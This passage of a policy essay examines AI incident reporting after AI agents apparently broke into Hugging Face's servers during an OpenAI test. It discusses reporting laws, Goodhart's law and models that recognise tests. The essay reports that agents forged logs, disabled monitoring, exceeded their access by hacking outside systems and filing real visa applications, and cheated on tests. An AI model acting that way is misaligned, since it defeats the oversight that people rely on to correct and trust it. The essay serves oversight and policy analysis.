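California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because nobody had been hurt by June 27. If it had, its 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, the day after the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, leaving 11 days before the break-in began to ask OpenAI why the test was still running.

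These signs are also easier to recognize in hindsight. A note asking for a missing file doesn't look like the start of a hacking campaign, and agents probably do thousands of equally odd things that lead nowhere. OpenAI has since searched its records with a program that reads the models' written reasoning, but it had improved that program using what it learned from the break-in. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, quotes the researcher Küsters, who points out that detecting a known case afterwards is different from raising an alarm during normal operation, when false alarms are a problem.

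### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to the others. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

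The most worrying finding is that agents worked out how to make a log show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one such forgery. All the forgeries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The count would have missed an agent that had erased all evidence of a forgery. But if that had happened, the investigators would have expected to find some half-successful attempts too, and they found none.

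The investigation had serious limits:

- OpenAI set the dates, and the researchers concentrated on July 7–13. The earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network and the company's response were all out of scope.
- The researchers spent six days on site with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, and the model they used was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious.
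- OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it and could have changed the records, though the researchers think this unlikely.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. The researchers say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Accident investigators with legal powers don't have this worry because they don't depend on invitations.

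Their report therefore gives a good account of what the agents did in one week, but it can't explain why the models behaved this way, because the causes lie partly in the models' training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full inquiry would need, including the ability to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior.

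### Who had to be told?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Mission Local reports. The only trigger that could have applied covers models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined that trigger's conditions in July. They found it arguable both that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the deception fell outside what the test was designed to elicit. The hardest condition to meet was that the event must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

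Arnold and Llerena noted that the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The investigators published their evidence of forged logs on August 26, 16 days after Snow's statement. That evidence strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether there was a catastrophic risk. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint, that developers must decide whether an event was deceptive or dangerous before they report it, even though reports are needed partly to find that out.

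California might have learned very little even from a compulsory report, because the state laws require little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena would also ask how long detection took and whether the developer had seen anything similar before. OpenAI's answer to the second question would have included the events of May and June.

OpenAI notified the EU. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (*Lawfare*) that the EU's AI Act made the break-in reportable but may not cover future incidents. Others doubt that it covered this one. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that the break-in caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents too, but its guidance isn't binding.

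Research and testing before a model goes on the market are also exempt. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market in July, but the exemption could matter more if a future attack involves only models that the developer has never released.

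The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August. It found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The request to Anthropic concerns a model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

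American states responded differently. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, and the Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) issued a subpoena on August 24. California sued on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found.

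California is therefore suing over an event that its own emergency agency thinks OpenAI didn't have to report to the state. The two positions are compatible, since a reporting threshold differs from a standard of care. But a lawsuit four months later is a poor substitute for a report, because it can't help anyone stop an attack in progress.

### Other models, other systems

The break-in led developers and outsiders to look for similar events, and they found some. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. In the other, a model sent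 the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

Outside researchers uncovered two more cases involving OpenAI. Its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki and written about 18,000 posts there to pass messages. Agents had also used RubyGems, a public library of software. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI says it couldn't confirm this.

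| Event | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | May | Outside researchers | September |
| German wiki | Spring, for two months | Outside researchers | By early September |
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | July |
| False police tip | July | Anthropic, in late September | October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | October |

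Outsiders were the first to notice three of the five near misses, and official reporting was uneven. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on September 18 that OpenAI had filed no formal EU report about RubyGems. News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv says it didn't, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesman who confirmed receiving a report but wouldn't say when it arrived. The date matters because the law requires developers to report "without undue delay".

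Fischer and Presta add two cases of slow disclosure. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox, and later apologized. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during another laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout up to the end of November had clearly met the definition in the three American state laws.

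### More reports, fewer escapes per hour

Nearly all of the incidents happened between the spring and July, but one became public in July and four in September and October. Disclosures rose later mostly because people had started looking for incidents.

Agent use was also growing. Matias and Zhang note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that an agent system Meta released in September quickly reached more than four million users. More scrutiny and more use would both raise the count even if the models behaved no worse.

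Here is an invented example in which an overseer's reports of agents escaping from tests triple in a year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported escapes | 100 | 300 |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 60 million |
| Reported escapes per million agent-hours | 10 | 5 |
| Share of escapes that someone notices and reports | 20% | 50% |
| True number of escapes | 500 | 600 |
| True escapes per million agent-hours | 50 | 10 |

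Reports have tripled, but the reported rate has halved. People also notice a larger share of the escapes than before, so the true rate has fallen further, by 80%. A developer could fairly say its agents had become much better behaved.

The public isn't any safer, though. The true number of escapes has risen from 500 to 600, so if each is as likely to end in catastrophe as before, the total risk has risen by 20%. If more capable agents also make each escape twice as dangerous, the increase is 140%. The rate per agent-hour is better for judging a developer's safeguards than the total, which better measures the danger to everyone else.

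Agent-hours may also be the wrong measure of exposure. In the Hugging Face case, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. A developer could get many more escapes from the same model by doubling the number of tasks it can't solve, or report a large improvement by removing them. Reporting agent-hours separately for different kinds of work, with hacking tests as their own category, would help.

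It is also unclear what should count as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident, or 700 if each agent counts separately. The visa applications could be one or 20. A company with tens of thousands of suspicious transcripts might have found tens of thousands of problems, or a handful that many agents ran into. Counting by cause would be more informative, but the causes have to be investigated first.

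A company can immediately publish how many records it searched. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records in the days after OpenAI's disclosure. If a search of that size found three incidents, the rate would be about one in 47,000. Another company could then repeat the search on similar records and compare the results.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

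On September 18, the think tank GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on how to repair these reporting systems. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations, and for each of them the year's events offer an example of what is missing:

| Recommendation | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Agents had administrator access to an OpenAI system two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face |
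| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The break-in and the visa applications both happened during tests |
| Require independent investigation of serious events | OpenAI chose the dates that outside investigators could examine |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Most of the transcripts that investigators received were missing some activity |
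| Try out safe harbors for candid, early reports | California's lawsuit cites problems that OpenAI itself disclosed |
| Require plans to fix failures, check on them and share the lessons | The message board was back a day after testing resumed |

The federal government moved partly in this direction in October, when three agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". As Hoefer summarizes it, this is an event in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The guidance also recommends that developers preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and find root causes before restarting a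 system.

The events of June 26 would count as a control incident under that definition. This is its main advantage over the state laws, which judge events by the harm they did. The definition of a near miss is looser. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and many of those attempts could foreseeably lead to an agent getting past a control. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report most such events periodically.

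The proposed safe harbor is the most contentious of the seven. It responds to the fear that a company's candid report will be used as evidence against it, as has already happened in California's case. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and Bonta cited the disclosure in his lawsuit the following month. OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face attack quiet after warning the victim, but outsiders were unlikely to discover the October problem, which happened inside the company. Another developer in the same position might now decide to say nothing.

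But a safe harbor broad enough to prevent this would have to block lawsuits by attorneys general as well as fines for late reports, and a careless company could then protect itself by reporting its failures quickly. A narrow version, which is easier to defend, would cover near misses that a developer reports within days and would lapse if the same failure happened again after the developer had promised to fix it.

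Matias and Zhang argue that current reporting rules are too narrow and that companies throughout the supply chain should report. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model can't see what people do with it, so a reporting duty limited to frontier developers would not cover the worm. Matias and Zhang also warn that models trained by trial and error have an incentive to mislead investigators, which GovAI's proposal for independent investigations would have to address.

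### Precursors of what?

The break-in can be read as an early stage of a catastrophe in which AI agents escape human control. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the outside investigators, suggests in its subtitle that the attack might be the last warning we get. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web, "We got lucky this time."

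Much of the evidence supports this reading. The agents got past the barriers separating them from each other, the block on internet access, and another company's defenses. Several of OpenAI's barriers depended on the same software system, so they shared a cause of failure. The agents obtained passwords to Hugging Face's live systems and administrator access at OpenAI, which might have let them do much more damage than they did. They seem to have held back mainly because more damage wouldn't have helped with the test. An agent with a more harmful aim and the same access would have met few further obstacles before July 19.

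On the other reading, these events predict only more events like themselves. The agents were trying to get test answers, and the tests combined impossible tasks with disabled safeguards, which is an unusual combination. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. Removing impossible tasks and building better sandboxes might eliminate such incidents without changing the risk that someone uses a model to make a pathogen. The study of American mines gives a reason for caution, because roof falls made up most of the near misses but few of the deaths.

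The answer depends on the incident. The visa applications and the false police tip look like cases of the second kind. A model could mistake a live website for a practice one many times without the error getting worse. For an overseer, the worrying part of the police tip is that Anthropic took about two months to notice it.

The Hugging Face attack fits the first reading better, but only for one type of catastrophe. It is a precursor to agents escaping control because it included several steps that such an escape would need, including coordination, forged records and access to the developer's own network. It provides almost no evidence about pathogen risks. Nobody can calculate a credible conditional probability for it, as nuclear analysts would, because nobody knows how often agents with that much access would go on to do catastrophic harm. It can still rank first among the year's known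 incidents.

The two readings also lead to different predictions. If the causes were impossible tasks and weak sandboxes, similar behavior should become rare once developers fix both, but if the cause is a more general tendency in the models, the behavior should also appear in ordinary work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. The agents that switched off monitoring were in use inside OpenAI, which is some evidence for the more general tendency. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had shown that this happened after its July and August repairs.

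## What happens when a warning measure becomes a target?

Suppose a regulator ranks AI developers by how often their agents escape from tests, and blocks new releases by the worst performer. Every developer then has a reason to lower its count, whether or not doing so makes a catastrophe less likely. Medicine has the most developed theory of this problem, because drug trials often track a marker such as blood pressure instead of waiting for patients to die.

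### Predicting an outcome and replacing it

A measure can predict an outcome without being a good replacement for it. Yellow-stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but scrubbing the fingers doesn't prevent the cancer.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test of whether a marker can replace an outcome in a trial. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets it out as four criteria:

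1. The treatment changes the outcome.
2. The treatment changes the surrogate.
3. The outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. The surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

In symbols, the last criterion is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Two otherwise similar patients may have the same blood pressure, one because of a pill and the other without treatment. If blood pressure is a perfect surrogate for strokes, they have the same chance of a stroke. But if the pill also thickens the blood, their chances differ, and blood pressure is a misleading way to judge that pill. A marker can meet the criteria for a surrogate with one treatment and fail them with another, so blood pressure may still be a good way to judge a different pill.

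### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which can cause extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these looked dangerous because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect these drugs to save lives.

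The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this. Its researchers recruited people who had survived a heart attack and still had frequent extra beats. They first gave everyone a drug to see whether it reduced the extra beats. By March 1989, it had done so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and the researchers had randomly assigned those patients to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo. The drugs had therefore already improved the warning sign in everyone being compared.

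The researchers soon stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the total deaths after an average of ten months, and the trial's final report divides them by cause:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
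| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate. The extra beats met Prentice's first three criteria but failed the fourth, because the drugs affected survival in some way that the extra beats didn't reflect.

Fainting, repeat heart attacks and other nonlethal problems were about equally common in both groups, so someone who counted only those would have wrongly concluded that the drugs were harmless.

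A follow-up trial of the third drug also ended early because of higher mortality, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. But the results don't show that these drugs are unsafe for everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied the results to patients with heart conditions that the trial never studied.

### Treating the symptom

A causal diagram helps to show what can go wrong. One arrow runs from damaged heart muscle to extra beats, and another runs from the damaged muscle to death. The extra beats therefore predict death, but a drug that removes them doesn't change the damaged muscle's effect on the risk of death. If the drug is also toxic, a third arrow runs from the drug to death.

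A hypothetical example shows how much the diagram matters. Suppose 10% of patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 4% of patients without them, and a drug removes all the extra beats.

| What causes the additional deaths | Death rate on the drug |
|---|---|
| The extra beats | 4% |
| Damaged muscle, which also causes the extra beats | 10% |
| Damaged muscle, plus a 5-point risk from the drug itself | 15% |

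The data look identical in all three cases before anyone takes the drug. The drug then eliminates the extra beats in all three, so we can tell which diagram is right only from the deaths.

AI developers could face the same ambiguity. Suppose a company's agents sometimes run commands without permission, and the company trains them with a penalty for each such command that its monitoring program detects. The training might remove the agents' tendency to work around obstacles, or stop only this expression of it. It might also teach the agents to avoid the monitor, which would make them more dangerous than before. The count of detected commands could fall to zero in all three cases, and developers have no record of AI catastrophes they could use to distinguish the cases.

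An overseer should therefore ask how a developer lowered its count. Taking away an agent's access to passwords directly limits the harm it can do. If the developer instead trained its agents against the monitor, it needs separate evidence that they haven't learned to hide their behavior.

Prentice's fourth criterion is probably too strict to use as a pass mark. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. Researchers can instead compare many trials and check whether the treatments that improved the marker most also improved the outcome most. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, markers are usually associated with the outcome in individual patients but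 less often pass this tougher test.

AI researchers could test a warning measure on lesser harms by comparing many model updates and checking whether those that most reduced unauthorized commands also most reduced customers' data losses. Showing that agents with more unauthorized commands lose more data wouldn't be enough, because a measure can predict losses even if improving it doesn't reduce them.

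### Goodhart's law

Discussing monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording this and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. The usual version is now "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

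Pushing a measure too far can be useless for the real goal or can harm it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the first case the weak law and the second the strong law. They prove that which law applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from the measure's errors, and chasing them can be counterproductive.

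Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Regressional:** picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors.
- **Extremal:** the measure reaches values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't change the goal.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different aims exploits the measure.

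The regressional kind can mislead an overseer even if everyone is honest. Suppose a developer trains ten equally safe versions of a model, gives each the same safety test, and releases the one with the highest score. If the test's random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, that score will overstate the model's safety by nearly 8 points on average. Testing the chosen version again and reporting only the new score corrects this error. A developer that also chooses the test can get an even higher score by picking one on which its models already do well.

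Developers can also fix only what the overseer counts, for example by training a model on the exact questions an evaluator asks. Similarly, BP reduced falls at its Texas City refinery without making an explosion less likely, and a penalty for high injury rates would have encouraged it to keep focusing on falls.

An extremal failure could occur if reports of users getting past a model's refusals fell close to zero. A drop from 1,000 reports a month to 500 might well mean better safeguards, but a drop to zero is more likely to mean that the detector has broken.

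The cheapest way to lower a count, though, is often to stop people from reporting.

### When fewer reports earn a reward

A work crew that shares a bonus for an injury-free month can earn it by working safely or by not reporting minor injuries, such as a sprained wrist. Deaths are harder to hide, so if incentives suppress reports, reported minor injuries should fall faster than deaths, as they did in American construction between 2010 and 2021. That pattern is only suggestive, because safer tools could have prevented minor injuries without preventing deaths.

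Insurance claims provide a better check. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from the same workers. At companies whose employees described a poor safety climate, 81% of the injuries that belonged in the logs were missing, compared with 47% at companies with a good climate, so the records were least complete at the companies that most needed an inspector's attention.

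This shows that under-reporting can be enormous, but not that bonuses cause it. When GAO reviewed the research on safety bonuses in 2012, it found only two studies that had looked for an effect on reporting, and neither found one. Experts told GAO that rewards for low injury rates could still discourage reports. Their concern is common and plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Evidence that protection encourages reporting is stronger, though imperfect. In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the controllers who filed them from punishment. Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system and about 980 in its first year. Danish airspace can't have become 65 times more dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from controllers reporting a larger share of incidents. But the same law made reporting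 compulsory and penalized failure to report, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the protection.

A regulator who judged Danish controllers by their number of reports would have mistaken this improvement for a sharp decline in safety. The American mines that reported 67% more near misses after a death would also have looked less safe by this measure. An overseer that introduces protection for AI developers should expect a jump in reports and treat the following year as the new baseline.

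### Models that recognize a test

An AI model, like a person, may respond to being measured. If it behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its score is a poor guide to its behavior in use, even if the developer reports every result honestly.

Models can recognize most current tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three closed-model families. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have gone from almost never remarking on tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

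*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study at OpenAI by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, found an even sharper contrast. It used six kinds of test, covering mathematics, coding, deception and cheating. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts of each kind as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that behaved well only when it could tell it was being tested would look almost perfect in such tests and misbehave in about 95% of its real work.

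Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model acts on the knowledge, however. These studies asked the models directly, and a model might never consider the question otherwise. The evidence on behavior is more mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings and restrictions. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. The correct explanation raised scores and a wrong one lowered them.
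- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the instructions began by mentioning a benchmark of agent behavior. The previous version barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task.

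These results conflict less than they seem to. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behavior also described what the benchmark measured, and that kind of information mattered in Hsu and Arnesen's study. A model's behavior may depend less on cues that it is being tested than on cues about what the examiner wants.

An overseer therefore can't correct for test recognition by lowering every safety score. Hsu and Arnesen's tests made the models look less safe than they were, while peralice's added sentence made one model look safer. If a regulator had set a 10% limit on cheating, Fable 5.2 would have passed with that sentence and failed without it.

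Developers don't always publish enough to show how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked a choice the model made to its recognition of a test, up from 36% or less for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or even in which direction.

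Some models also interfere with the test. The UK AI Security Institute reports that during a hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to complete, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the computers running the evaluation. The attempt did no damage and set off an alarm. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases.

### What has worked against gaming

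The best evidence for independent audits comes from pollution control. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

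The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show whether the payment, the assignment or the random checks mattered most. It still supports the objection to letting AI developers hire their own verifiers. The random checks would be harder to copy with AI, because a model may behave differently when it is tested again, whereas an engineer can remeasure a chimney's smoke.

Random checks also need a penalty large enough to deter developers from hiding incidents. Suppose hiding an incident saves a developer $10 million and an auditor has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it. The penalty must exceed $200 million to make hiding it unprofitable on average. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which wouldn't deter this developer even if detection were certain. Most of the deterrence would have to come from lawsuits, lost customers or the developer's own scruples.

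Using several measures helps only if they have different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 recognized every kind of test in the OpenAI study, so adding another of the same sort would provide little protection. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who search for failures. These methods differ more from one another, though a model that hides its intentions well could still defeat all of them.

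Williams and colleagues tested one way of making evaluations harder to recognize. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each, and had a new model write a replacement. They measured how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehavior and used the results to forecast the rates after release. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

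Across several GPT-5 releases, when the rate of a type of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, and the worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Rare failures are a bigger problem, because if a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

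The method also helps an overseer because the developer has to commit to a number that others can later check. At present the developer also measures what happens after release, so the check depends on the accuracy of the developer's own records. Outsiders can make rougher estimates with public data. Williams and colleagues' estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4 when they used public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data.

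An overseer could also keep the reports it learns from separate from the measures it uses to punish developers, as NASA does with pilots' confidential reports. But it may then learn of a dangerous developer and be unable to act. Denmark's law suggests a compromise: punishing concealment instead of the event. A developer would not be fined for an escape it promptly reported, but would face a large fine if an auditor discovered one it had hidden. Nobody has yet tested this on AI developers.

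Paying for disclosure would be riskier. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A developer paid for each near miss it reported could likewise cause more of them by testing more recklessly. A safer reward, such as a lower fine or a lighter inspection schedule, would depend on how quickly and fully the developer reported an event, not on how many it had.
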